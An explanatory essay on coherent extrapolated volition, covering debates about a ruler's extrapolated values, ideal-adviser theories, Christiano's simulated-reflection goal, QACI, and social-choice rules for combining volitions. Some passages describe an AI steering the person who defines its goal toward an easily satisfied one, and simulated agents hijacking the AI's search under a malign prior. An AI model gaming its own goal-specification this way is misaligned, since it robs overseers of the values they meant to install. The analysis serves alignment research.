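A person who wants to extrapolate only their own volition because they distrust everyone else's evidently expects the two to differ, which gives everyone else a reason to object. If they expect the two to agree, they can still argue that one person is easier to extrapolate. This is a reasonable engineering argument, and project members can use it to justify extrapolating only themselves, but its strength depends on how good the extrapolation is and how much the members would care about outsiders.

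### What would a cruel ruler want?

In April 2026, Habryka took Putin as the hardest case, in a quickly written post that he hoped someone would improve on. He imagines a Putin who has everything he wants, no longer has to hold on to power in Russia, can learn any fact and can make himself smarter and wiser. Many people in AI debates believe that this Putin would still do terrible things with the world. Habryka thinks much of that belief comes from a habit of seeing enemy leaders as evil in every respect.

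Habryka mainly argues that the need to hold on to power explains much of what looks like cruelty. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off, crush rivals and suppress everyone else, whatever he would personally like. Once the ruler no longer needs to do this, he is left with friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty that most humans share. Habryka expects most animals, and today's AI systems if left to extrapolate themselves without supervision, to end up with values much further from ours, and he doesn't claim that all minds would come to agree.

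One commenter cites Stalin and North Korea's Kim dynasty as evidence against this, since they became more brutal once nobody could check them. These cases don't refute Habryka, because neither Stalin nor the Kims had the security or the long reflection he imagines, but they make it harder to assume that cruelty fades when the pressure goes. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply posted on 6 May 2026, looked informally at hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure. About half seemed pretty good, while the rest served the nobles around them and ignored the commoners. Another participant suspected that accounts of the second group were partly shaped by the old story of the good king with bad advisers.

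A ruler might also make others suffer as a means to something else. Habryka replies that the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mindless mass of muscle and fat, or a factory process. Similarly, a being designed only to admire a ruler would be so specialised that it probably couldn't suffer. But by the same reasoning, it probably couldn't be happy either. A universe full of admirers with no inner life would be close to the empty universe that Habryka most wants to avoid.

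Thane Ruthenis, replying to the post, thought many people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, or like having a group they may be cruel to. The suffering would then be the purpose, so victims who couldn't suffer wouldn't serve it. Ruthenis also doubted that a selfish ruler would fill the cosmos with flourishing people. Such a ruler might store most of its resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court that lived and died at his whim, and the court's misery would then be a large part of everything that existed. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children who have children of their own, and that this alone would eventually fill the cosmos. Ruthenis still expected Putin's control of a very capable AI to turn out worse than human extinction.

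They also disagree about how well hatred survives reflection. Habryka grants that a ruler might torture his enemy Bob forever, but thinks the harm would outweigh the good in the rest of the future only if the ruler created something like trillions of copies of Bob. Habryka expects few people to want that after thinking about it. A commenter replied that someone who hates Bob enough would see that reflection might end Bob's pain, and so would arrange the reflection to preserve the hatred. This is a problem especially for Yudkowsky's proposal, under which the AI should extrapolate people as they would want it to. Fred asked for help in overcoming his hatred, but another man might ask the AI not to change his.

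Zach Stein-Perlman worries that Putin wouldn't reflect much, because people dislike changing their minds and might ignore an AI that contradicted their convictions or implied that they were bad. Habryka finds it hard to imagine this lasting for centuries, because Putin understands the value of intelligence and would want more of it. Another commenter points out that Putin could become far more intelligent without examining his values, and might fix them in place because his present values recommended it. Habryka accepts that most of the ways Putin could come to power would be "much dumber" than the one in Habryka's post. His argument is about an AI that follows Putin's extrapolated volition, so it offers little reassurance about an AI that follows Putin's orders.

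The participants gave numerical estimates, none of them based on measurement. Habryka was over 90% confident about Putin, and thought there was about a 3% chance that Putin actively wants to torture people. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that between 5% and 50% of people would go on hurting others for non-strategic reasons even if they felt completely secure. One commenter there estimated that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, or 10% of those likely to take power. Another thought that fewer than 5% would want suffering on a large scale, and objected that the 5% to 50% estimate also counts someone who takes revenge on a few enemies and otherwise builds a good world.

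More evidence about psychology wouldn't fully settle the dispute. One critic of Habryka would rather have no future than a newly created paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows. Someone with that view could accept Habryka's whole account of Putin and still reject his conclusion.

Habryka's conclusion is more modest than the title suggests. He compares Putin's volition with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values to criticise people who would risk such a universe to stop China from building an aligned AI first. He still wants broad representation, would prefer his own values to Putin's, and warns against rewarding whoever races fastest. So he gives no reason to choose one ruler's volition when everybody's is available. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* argues for a group over an individual because the group's kind members might choose good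 things for everyone, while the indifferent ones wouldn't mind.

### How alike would people become?

Habryka's argument works only if people's reflective wishes are fairly similar, at least compared with those of other minds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this in *An even deeper atheism*, where he asks whether we can trust the values other humans would hold on reflection any more than an AI's. He starts from the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI treat AIs as outsiders and want too much control over the values that shape the future. He finds parts of this complaint implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

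Yudkowsky's sum of 245 parts shows why the worry can also apply to people. Suppose Fred and Steve share 240 parts, and each has five of his own. An AI that maximises Fred's sum has no reason to preserve Steve's five. Steve is still much better off than he would be with an AI that had only ten of the parts. He may not care if the missing five concern pizza, but if one of them is his freedom to live differently from Fred, he has lost something important, even though Fred's values are 98% the same as his.

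People often change one another's minds and agree afterwards that the change was an improvement. This agreement is weak evidence of what they would conclude if they reflected separately, because people who argue with each other live in the same societies and tend to conform. People may also agree on rules while disagreeing on aims. Two societies with quite different aims would both benefit from rules against theft and broken promises, but an AI with enough power to decide how everyone uses the cosmos would still have to choose between those aims.

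How similar people's volitions turn out to be also depends on what the AI extrapolates. In the discussion of Habryka's post, one commenter suggests that neuroscience might identify a decision procedure common to all humans, which genes, culture and experience fill in differently for each person. Putin and his victims will have nearly the same volition if the AI extrapolates mainly from the common part, but their volitions could differ greatly if it uses everything particular to each person. Another commenter insists that the particulars count in full, and concedes that ancient Greeks might still want glorious deaths in battle after reflecting.

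Designers could therefore guarantee convergence by leaving out of the extrapolation whatever makes people differ from one another. This might protect everyone from a cruel ruler, but only by replacing his volition with that of a standard human being, and somebody would have to decide what counts as standard.

### The ideal adviser

All of this assumes that Fred has one extrapolated volition to compare with Steve's. Philosophers who tried to define what is good for a single person found problems with that assumption long before CEV was proposed.

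Philosophers who define a person's good in terms of desire began from cases in which people want the wrong thing by mistake. You may want to drink from a glass because you believe it holds water when it holds bleach, so it seems better to define your good as what you would want if you were fully informed. But if you want to see a film, it is good for you to look up when it starts, and your fully informed self wouldn't want to look it up because that self already knows. Several philosophers therefore asked what the informed self would advise you to do. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning.

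Rosati (1995) named these "Ideal Advisor" theories. Loeb (1995) attributes the appeal of full-information theories to the intuitions that something can be good for you only if it has some connection with what moves you, and that your motives are better when you know the facts. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommended theories in this family for advanced AI. They first considered an AI that simply satisfies people's desires, and concluded that it might be easier for it to rewire everyone to enjoy lying quietly on the ground.

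An AI can't use such a theory without a procedure it can carry out. A commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post compares the task with programming a computer to play chess. Telling the program to make wise and well-informed moves is useless, but a program that can compute whether a position is won can search for moves that lead to one. For humans, the commenter proposes that the AI build an accurate model of how a person decides and separate the person's values from their beliefs. The AI would then replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. With the new beliefs, for example, a person who would have chosen bleach chooses water. The commenter concedes that an accurate model of a human would be messy, and that neither adding knowledge nor running the model for longer would necessarily produce a consistent set of goals.

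### Sobel's objections

The philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to ideal advisers in 1994, and Muehlhauser and Williamson ask how far each applies to personal extrapolated volition.

Sobel calls one objection "too many voices". Your outlook changes over time, so the ideal version of you at twenty may give different advice from the ideal version of you at sixty. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and showing that they all agree would take a further argument. If you combine their advice instead, you have to decide how much a strong wish at twenty counts against a mild one at sixty. CEV has the same difficulty in comparing one person's wishes with another's.

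Two other objections concern experience. Sobel argues that you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make you unable to experience another without bias. Forty years in a monastery, for example, would presumably affect how someone experienced running a nightclub. His best remedy is to have the adviser live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may not be much like having lived it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Designers could require an adviser who stays sane, but anyone able to do so might be too unlike you to speak for you.

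Sobel's premise is too strong if it means that nobody can ever compare lives. In an example from a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about his argument, Alice spends a day reading a good book while angry baboons beat up Bob. Alice clearly had the better day. The example doesn't settle harder comparisons, such as the monastery and the nightclub, but an AI may not need to settle those to protect people from obvious harms like Bob's.

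Sobel's last objection is that the adviser may decide you would be better off dead. After experiencing something close to perfection, they might see your life as you would see it after severe brain damage. They would be judging your life by how far it falls short of theirs rather than by how good it is. People commonly feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, so an adviser who imagined stepping down into your life could easily judge it too harshly. An AI might correct for this before taking the advice, but then the AI, or whoever designed it, has to decide which of the adviser's reactions are mistakes.

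### A parliament of one person

Muehlhauser and Williamson reply to Sobel with a model based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's. The AI simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. It then appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with one another. A version who cares a lot about music and little about travel could support another's travel plans in return for a vote on music.

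The AI can combine the views of the parliament's members through voting and trading. Nobody has to live several lives and forget them, so the two objections about amnesia no longer apply. The paper acknowledges that the last objection may still hold, since a parliament of greatly improved people could look down on the present person just as a single adviser might.

They also defend the model by distinguishing two uses of an ideal adviser. A philosopher who uses one to *define* a person's good needs a plausible answer in every case, while an AI that uses one to *find out* what is good for a person needs only answers that are accurate enough. That is a fair reply to demands for perfection, but the AI will also act on what it finds, and a small error might have very large effects.

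The parliament also has problems. Each member has lived only one life and may overvalue or undervalue parts of it. If most paths drive the person mad, most randomly selected members would be mad and would decide the vote. An accurate simulation might create beings to whom we have moral obligations. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this by not simulating anyone in full detail.

More seriously, the parliament needs a rule for combining its members' views, which a one-person design had seemed to avoid. Someone has to decide which versions of the person get seats, how many votes each has and what happens if they cannot agree. An AI built on one person's volition therefore still faces a smaller version of the problem of combining all of humanity's volitions, though versions of one person probably have more in common than different people do.

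### Different paths of reflection

Even a fair parliament's decision depends on which paths the AI explores. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The patterns are probably not conscious, and he can't explain their appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. The present Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be an appalling mistake.

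Joe would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but his agreement wouldn't show whether the process had taught him something or turned him into someone else. Carlsmith describes a smaller case, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers think it showed them a better way to live, while an altruist who hasn't read it may call it brainwashing. An AI extrapolating that altruist has to decide whether "knew more" includes having read the novel.

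Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right process, and finds problems with each. Designers could fix it without consulting the person's attitudes, for example by requiring full information. That would correct the person's mistakes about how to get what they want, but it would not settle which wish to give up when two conflict. Designers could use the person's present attitudes, but these may be confused or may not address the choice. Or they could use the attitudes the person would have after reflection, but they would need the process to discover those. He concludes that people can't spend forever trying to match who they would become, and have to create themselves through the choices they make now. If he is right, an AI that extrapolates a person sometimes makes those choices for them while appearing to report what they already wanted.

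The order of the steps can matter as much as their content. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* gives the example of Hitler gaining complete knowledge and control over his own mind. If knowledge comes first, he learns that Jews didn't cause what he blamed on them and gives up his antisemitism. If control comes first, he notices that his values might drift and locks in his Nazi ideals before he learns anything that could change them. The post presents knowledge first as the better order, but notes that a biased mind may misread even perfect information. Making the mind more rational beforehand would already be a form of self-modification.

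One commenter answers that Hitler would have no reason to fix a belief in place if it was only a means to something else. Another says that a correct reasoner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in. Both replies work for mistaken beliefs, but some wishes don't depend on beliefs about the world. Another participant in the same discussion gives the example of beer, which many people dislike until they get used to it. You can end up satisfied whether you acquire the taste or never start drinking it, and no overlooked fact makes either outcome your real preference.

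A third commenter argues that CEV already handles this. The AI should consider every order, treat the differences between the branches as spread, and act only on what they have in common. This matches Yudkowsky's paper and would stop the AI from imposing a taste for beer, but it leaves open how much weight each branch gets. Paul Christiano's formal proposal, which relies on one person's simulated reflection, has to specify the conditions of that reflection in advance.

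The participants also discussed letting the original person supervise the changes. In one version, the person tries a modification for a while and then returns to their earlier self, who reads a record of the trial and decides whether to make the change permanent. Short trials would catch a modification that goes badly wrong at once, but would miss a long series of small, individually reasonable steps that ends with someone the original person would have detested. Only a much longer trial would reveal that. The earlier self also has to understand the record, and a later self that is far more intelligent and has become cruel may know how to write one that wins approval.

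## Formal goals built on one person's simulated reflection

Anyone who wants an AI to act on a person's reflection has to specify exactly how that reflection goes, and two proposals try to do this mathematically. Christiano published one in April 2012. Tamsin Leake, a researcher at the alignment group Orthogonal, later proposed the other, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). In both, the AI's goal depends on what a particular person would answer in circumstances that may never occur.

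### A person, a simulated room and a number

Christiano wanted to leave the philosophy to somebody with more time. People who fear an imminent disaster can't first settle what is good, but they may be able to describe a person who has centuries to work on it. With Fred as that person, the definition goes roughly as follows:

1. Record a large amount of what Fred sees and how he responds.
2. Find the simplest mathematical model that reproduces the record, and call it H.
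3. Put H in a simulated environment where Fred has an extremely powerful computer and as much time as he needs.
4. Let U be the number that the whole process finally returns. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

The AI can affect a number that mathematics already fixes because Fred can use his computer to write a program that models the outside universe, including the AI, and scores what happens there. If the process returns that score, the AI can raise it only by making the outside world better by the judgement Fred reaches after centuries of thought. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, describes a simpler version in which Fred writes down a utility function and the AI maximises it.

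### Acting on an answer that nobody has computed

The AI can't run this process, because Fred's simulated computer may be far more powerful than the AI's own, so it has to reason about the result instead. The blog post compares U with the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but impossible to count. Mathematicians still know a lot about that number. For example, they know that roughly one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the integers in that range is prime.

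An AI could similarly learn about Fred's conclusions by reading what people write, watching them and asking them questions. It might be almost certain that he wouldn't want everyone dead, but quite unsure what he would think about forests. Suppose it could replace a forest with computers, and it assigns a 60% chance to Fred being mildly in favour (a value of 1) and a 40% chance to him being appalled (a value of −10). Replacing the forest then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so the AI leaves it alone even though it doesn't know what Fred would decide.

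This works only if the AI understands the definition about as well as its designers do. A weaker system might never work out that the number reflects somebody's considered opinion, and then it couldn't tell which actions would serve its goal.

Fred's model of the outside world also creates a weakness. If he decides what to write by predicting the AI, it might behave in whatever way leads him to write a goal that is easy to satisfy. One participant in a forum discussion of the proposal considered this a strong argument against the approach. Another replied that the simulation should take no input from the AI, and that Fred should take the AI into account only once he knows how to do so safely. That may be right, but everyone's safety would then depend on Fred's caution.

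### Replacing the question

QACI identifies a day in a user's life and leaves the user in the world where they live. A program sends the user a large file of random text, called the question. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, called the answer. The AI does nothing until the answer arrives. From then on, its goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained something else. The original question can be meaningless because it is used only to identify one moment in history. A long enough random file works because it is unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance.

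Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, start from all the universes that a computer could in principle simulate, and give more weight to those with simpler descriptions. In each universe they look for a pair of programs, f and g, that can take the world apart and put it back together:

f(w) = (q, τ)

g(q′, τ) = w′

Here w is the state of the world when the question q is on the user's computer, and τ is everything else in that state. The program g replaces q with a new question, q′. This gives w′, a world that is otherwise as close as possible to the real one. The laws of physics determine what happens next, including the user's answer. The AI can make the best guess its computing resources allow, without having to simulate all of this in detail.

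A day is too short to work out what people value, so the proposal links many such days. The user first receives a request for a utility function that represents human values. Their answer becomes the next question, and the same user, with no memory of the previous round, tries to improve on it. This continues until an answer begins with an agreed phrase and gives the finished goal in formal code. The user can also request a more complicated arrangement, such as fifty chains that start from different prompts and another chain that compares their results.

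The formal version requires a score for each action the AI could take. Leake and Persson considered requiring a utility function over worlds instead, but saw no benefit in it. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano was less sure that scoring actions is a satisfactory substitute.

### Could the person let everyone decide?

Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* has a heading for QACI as an implementation of CEV, although the basic version consults only one user. A process that starts with one person could still take others into account. Fred has enough computing power to model everyone alive, and could write a goal that counts all their extrapolated wishes. He could also create wiser advisers inside the simulation to write the goal. The QACI user could phone other people during the day, or spend the early rounds designing a fair procedure. Designers can also widen the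 group themselves by sending questions to many people and letting them confer by video.

But neither definition requires Fred or the user to share power. As with personal extrapolated volition, Steve's wishes count only if Fred gives them weight. If Fred promised beforehand to include everyone, that would be some evidence of what he would do, but after two hundred years he might consider the promise a mistake. Designers could reject any goal that doesn't count everyone, but they would then have to define what counting everyone means, which is the kind of question they wanted to leave to Fred.

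Even a generous Fred has to choose who counts and how to combine their wishes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects to giving a "philosopher-sovereign" this role and expects the choice of brain to be extremely controversial. It suggests simulating many people, possibly everyone, and looking for a consensus, but notes that this comes close to CEV and favors using CEV in the first place. This comparison leaves out an advantage of Christiano's design, which is that one person and a room are easier to specify than a rule for combining the wishes of eight billion people. If Fred is wise and fair, he can work on that rule for centuries.

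### Finding the right person in the data

The simplest model of Fred's record might not be a model of Fred, a problem Christiano had warned about the year before in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). If the universe follows simple deterministic laws, the shortest way to reproduce Fred's behaviour may be to describe the entire universe and his location in it. That description matches the record but doesn't separate Fred from everything around him, so it's unclear what it would mean to put it in a simulated room. A similar problem arises if a much more powerful agent is simulating Fred, since the shortest description might then include the simulator.

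More data would help rule out models with ordinary mistakes, such as damaged memories, because they would soon predict the wrong behaviour. But it wouldn't rule out a model that matches the record perfectly and differs from Fred only in the simulated room, where nobody has observed him.

QACI avoids moving the user into an artificial room, but it must still find the right files in the right universe. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes programs for extracting data that are expected to return "garbage" in the great majority of other worlds, with the hope that the correct cases will be frequent enough to outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson later added several safeguards. The AI receives two very large collections of data, one made before the question and one after, to help it work out which universe it is in. These could include its own code and a copy of Wikipedia.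 If the question file appears at several times, the search favors the closest one, so that an attacker who makes another copy elsewhere can't easily capture the search.

Leake and Persson also require each answer to carry a signature, a long string that is very hard to compute. Without one, the search might settle on a program that generates a fake answer instead of finding a real one in the world. The signature has to be easy for people to produce but too hard for the AI. They suggest producing it with a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary computers. They don't yet have a formal way to check that nothing inside the search is computing the signature, and leave this for later.

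### Centuries alone, or one day at a time

Even with the right person, the simulated reflection can go wrong. Centuries in a room might drive Fred mad, or slowly turn him into someone the original Fred would never have trusted with the job. Designers can try to prevent this through the environment they give him, but their choices then affect his conclusions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the simulation, but people's ability to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what makes them care about others. Designers also have to decide how long the simulation runs. According to the post, nobody has useful intuitions about the right length, even though people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years.

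A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* likes Christiano's design because it assumes little about the nature of morality. The commenter also thinks that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on how they compete for status, and that some people want to protect their views from further reflection. Fred would have nobody to compete with in his room, but he would bring the views he had formed outside it, and centuries of free time wouldn't help if he already wanted to stop reflecting.

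QACI reduces the danger of madness because no copy of the user lives through more than one day. Each round starts again with the same person in the same state of mind, and only the file changes. This limits how much each copy can learn from earlier ones. One description of the scheme allows files of a gigabyte. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for ten hours a day covers about 150,000 words, or roughly a megabyte, so the whole file would take nearly three years to read. Each copy therefore has to rely on summaries and software that earlier copies wrote, and has only a day to decide whether to trust them.

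Here too, very detailed predictions could create beings who can suffer. Leake answers that an AI with a good goal would care about what happens inside its computations as well as outside them. That should work once the AI has a fair idea of what its goal is, but it may need to make some of these predictions to form that idea.

### Small errors over many rounds

A chain of rounds can go wrong even if each round is quite reliable. If every round has a 1% chance of introducing an error that nobody later corrects, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 90% chance of completing a century of daily rounds (about 36,500) without such an error, the user would have to make one at most about once every 350,000 rounds on average.

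These figures are too pessimistic if later rounds can repair mistakes. Suppose a sound file still goes wrong 1% of the time, but each round has a 20% chance of repairing a faulty one. In the long run, the share of rounds that end with a faulty file settles at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 4.8%

however long the chain becomes. What matters, then, is whether the user can recognise the errors. Starting each round with the same person helps here, because no copy has had years to get used to a gradual change. But a bad argument that convinces the user today would probably convince them again in the next round, and all fifty parallel chains might accept it.

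People also disagree about how much a remaining error matters. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* expresses the same worry as Yudkowsky about goals that are only nearly correct. It considers the possibility that the right answer is so striking that any long reflection would find it, but treats this as too uncertain to bet the future on. Some defenders of extrapolation, including Yudkowsky, would accept any of several good endpoints, even one picked at random, but only if the process was sound. Their tolerance is little help if the user has gone mad or accepted a false argument.

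### Hypotheses that contain agents

Both designs favour simple explanations of the data, and the Solomonoff prior is one way to make this precise. It gives every computer program that might have produced the data a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. A program 20 bits shorter than another therefore starts with about a million times the weight.

Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in them. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, argues that such beings would have both the motive and the ability to influence the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. In Fred's case, they might arrange for their universe to output an exact copy of his record. A search for the simplest model of Fred could then select the program that simulates their universe. That program would behave like Fred wherever anyone could check, but in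 the simulated room it would write down a goal that suited the beings.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. Beings inside a program therefore couldn't use it or simulate anyone who did, which makes it unclear how they would find people to influence. Xu's argument refers to universes that use "a version of" the prior, and a real AI would have to use an approximation, so the objection is strongest against the idealised argument. The practical danger depends on whether those beings could predict the approximation well enough to exploit it.

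*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* moves somewhat away from an earlier view that was sceptical for a different reason. On that view, if the best available reasoning leads you to think you may be in a simulation whose owners interfere with it, you should take that possibility seriously, and it isn't an error for the prior to do the same. Even if the earlier view is correct about what to believe, Fred's design could still have a problem, because the designers wanted Fred's answer, and a well-founded belief that someone has tampered with it doesn't give them that.

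Leake and Persson call the corresponding cases in QACI hijacked simulations. Their formula combines the scores from all the hypotheses about where the question is, so a hijacked simulation can affect the AI's choice even if its hypothesis isn't the most likely. They suggest averaging the scores, or perhaps using a bargaining rule that makes it harder for one scoring function to threaten another. They also wonder whether an AI with a utility function over worlds could decide that it has little influence in hijacked simulations and concentrate on the real world. They say it isn't clear how to do this or whether it would help.

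## Combining many volitions, and when the result is one person's choice

Leake and Persson considered bargaining as a way to combine rival guesses about a single user. CEV needs a rule that combines the extrapolated wishes of about eight billion people into a course of action for the AI. The rule has to work for any wishes the extrapolation produces, even when people disagree about how to settle disagreements. Yudkowsky described the kind of result he wanted, in which a determined minority can hold back a half-hearted majority, but gave no formula for reaching it.

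Fred can object if an AI extrapolates his volition badly. Thomas Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that humanity can't object in the same way, because a group has no single voice until somebody chooses a rule for producing one. Reasonable-sounding rules lead to very different conclusions about what the group wants.

It is tempting to conclude that every such rule must end up following one person, and a well-known theorem seems to support this.

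### Arrow's theorem

If the AI knows only how each person ranks the options, it can't always choose between them by majority preference. Suppose a third of the people rank three worlds A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever world the AI chooses, a majority prefers another one.

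The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in the 1950s whether any other rule would do better. His theorem concerns a finite group of two or more people and at least three options. Each person ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and the rule must turn these rankings into one group ranking that never runs in a circle. It must also meet three conditions:

- **All rankings allowed.** The rule gives an answer for every combination of individual rankings.
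- **Unanimity.** If everyone strictly prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where they put C.

Arrow proved that any rule that meets all of these conditions has a dictator, one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

A voting system can avoid having a dictator by breaking one of the theorem's other conditions. For example, suppose five people each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three of them rank the worlds A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the last two people now move C below A, A gets 8 points and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. This rule has no dictator, but it breaks independence. That could be a serious weakness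 in a system that guides a very capable AI, since the AI could think of any number of new options, and adding one might change which of the old ones wins.

CEV doesn't have to meet all of Arrow's conditions either. It can leave a question undecided, so it doesn't need a complete group ranking. Dropping that requirement doesn't help much by itself. Later theorems show that such a rule gives joint control to some set of people, each of whom can block any change. This set may be a small oligarchy, or it may include everyone, which gives every person a veto.

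The more useful difference is that CEV takes account of how strongly people want things, while Arrow's rules use only the order in which people rank them. But to escape Arrow's result this way, the AI has to compare the strength of one person's wishes with another's. It isn't enough to know how strongly Steve wants each thing compared with the other things he wants, if the AI can't compare this with Fred's wishes. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds in that case.

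### Comparing Fred's wishes with Steve's

Economists usually use a utility function to represent how strongly a person wants each outcome. They set its numbers so that the person prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. These numbers have no natural unit. If U describes Steve's wishes, then so does 1,000 × U, because both lead to the same choices. Adding a constant to U doesn't change his choices either.

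When an AI adds up different people's utilities, the result depends heavily on the unit used for each person. Suppose Fred's utilities run from 0 to 1 and Steve's from 0 to 1,000, and the AI is deciding whether to demolish Fred's house. Demolition would be the worst thing that could happen to Fred and would slightly improve Steve's view.

| | Fred | Steve | Sum | Sum with Steve on a scale of 0 to 1 |
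|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the house | 1 | 400 | 401 | **1.4** |
| Demolish it | 0 | 402 | **402** | 0.402 |

With the original numbers, Steve gets his way even though he barely cares. The sum will follow Steve in nearly every disagreement.

One repair is to put everyone on the same scale before adding. Dolores, in *Brief Question about FAI approaches*, a forum post, proposed an AI that asks models of people how satisfied they are and maximises the average. When commenters objected that there was no standard way to compare people, the discussion turned to the following formula:

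normalised U(x) = (U(x) − U_min) / (U_max − U_min)

Each person's worst outcome now counts as 0 and their best as 1. This saves Fred's house, but it assumes that everyone's best outcome matters equally, and we can't establish that from their choices.

It also makes the weight of a person's everyday wishes depend on their extreme ones. A commenter in the discussion imagines two people with the same preferences, except that one of them strongly wants the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars. If this matters to her nine times as much as everything else combined, her ordinary wishes fit into a tenth of her scale, while the other person's fill all of his. If the AI can't change the number of stars, he counts ten times as much as she does on everything it can affect.

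The formula doesn't work for someone whose utility has no upper limit, such as a person who always wants one more kitten. A finite universe might set a limit, but each kitten would then count for almost nothing. Another suggestion from the discussion is to set the scale using familiar outcomes. That would avoid the problem with the stars, but someone would have to choose the outcomes. A person with an extreme wish about an unfamiliar outcome could also still outweigh everybody else.

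Designers could instead rescale each person's scores so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how much the scores differ across the available options. Cederborg shows how a single person could determine the result under this rule. In his example, Bob gives the highest possible score to exactly one option and the lowest to all the others. Because nearly all of Bob's scores are the same, their variance is tiny, and matching it to everyone else's means scaling his scores up enormously.

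Suppose there are 10²² options and the rule counts them all equally. After the adjustment, Bob's favourite is worth about √(10²²) = 10¹¹ more to him than any other option. For someone who considers half the options good and the other half bad, a good option is worth only 2 more than a bad one. If eight billion such people all consider Bob's favourite bad, their combined loss is at most 1.6 × 10¹⁰, which is less than Bob's gain, so the rule chooses his favourite.

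Bob isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, because the rule applies the same formula to everyone and he wins only through the unusual pattern of his wishes. That distinction makes little practical difference to the people he outvotes. Scaling each person's wishes from 0 to 1 would limit Bob's influence, since his favourite outcome could add only 1 to the total.

Cederborg notes that researchers developed variance normalisation mainly for combining one person's moral theories, where the problem is much less likely to arise because a person usually weighs a few possible actions and believes in no theory like Bob's. An AI chooses among vast numbers of possible futures for billions of people, and one person like Bob might be enough to cause the problem.

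### What Harsanyi's theorem settles

A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) thought that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi was more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. Harsanyi assumed that each person handles risk by maximising expected utility, and that the group should too. If nobody prefers B to A and at least one person prefers A, the group must prefer A. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the group. Under these conditions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum:

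W(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where the weights can all be positive. An AI that combines people's wishes in any other way has to break one of the assumptions. It might, for example, turn down something that everybody would prefer.

The theorem gives the form of the rule but doesn't determine the weights. A weight of 1 on Steve's scale of 0 to 1,000 has the same effect as a weight of 1,000 on a scale of 0 to 1, so choosing the weights raises the problem of comparing people again. The weights could also be positive but extremely unequal. If everyone except Steve has a weight of one in a trillion, the sum satisfies every condition and still matches Steve's preferences almost all the time.

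Some people also reject the assumption that a group should treat risk as an individual does. Suppose Fred and Steve want the same diamond equally, and their preferences have equal weight. The weighted sum is the same whether Fred is given the diamond or they toss a coin for it, although most people would consider the coin toss fairer.

The theorem also treats kind and cruel wishes alike. If enough people enjoy Steve's pain, their enjoyment can outweigh his suffering in the sum.

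### A parliament of delegates

Bargaining seems to avoid the need for a common scale, because each party only has to compare a proposed deal with what they would get without one. The version of CEV that Cederborg criticises relies on bargaining between delegates. Like the parliament of one person's possible selves, whose members trade and vote, it adapts an idea from Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty* (2009). Bostrom proposed a parliament for individuals who are unsure which moral theory is right, with delegates for each theory in proportion to its probability. He developed the idea with Toby Ord and called it a kind of metaphor that left some details open.

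Arbital suggests using such a parliament for CEV, with people in place of theories. Someone who cares a lot about animals could use most of their influence to protect them and give way on other questions. They wouldn't have to take control of the AI, since most people would presumably have little interest in harming animals if they could have whatever they wanted.

Under an ordinary majority vote, the delegates of a united majority would have no reason to bargain. Cederborg imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and have a mild preference for the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any rule that always picks the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote would choose this outcome, however little the majority cared. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority that cared so little, but a sufficiently powerful AI could carry out the policy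 at no risk to them.

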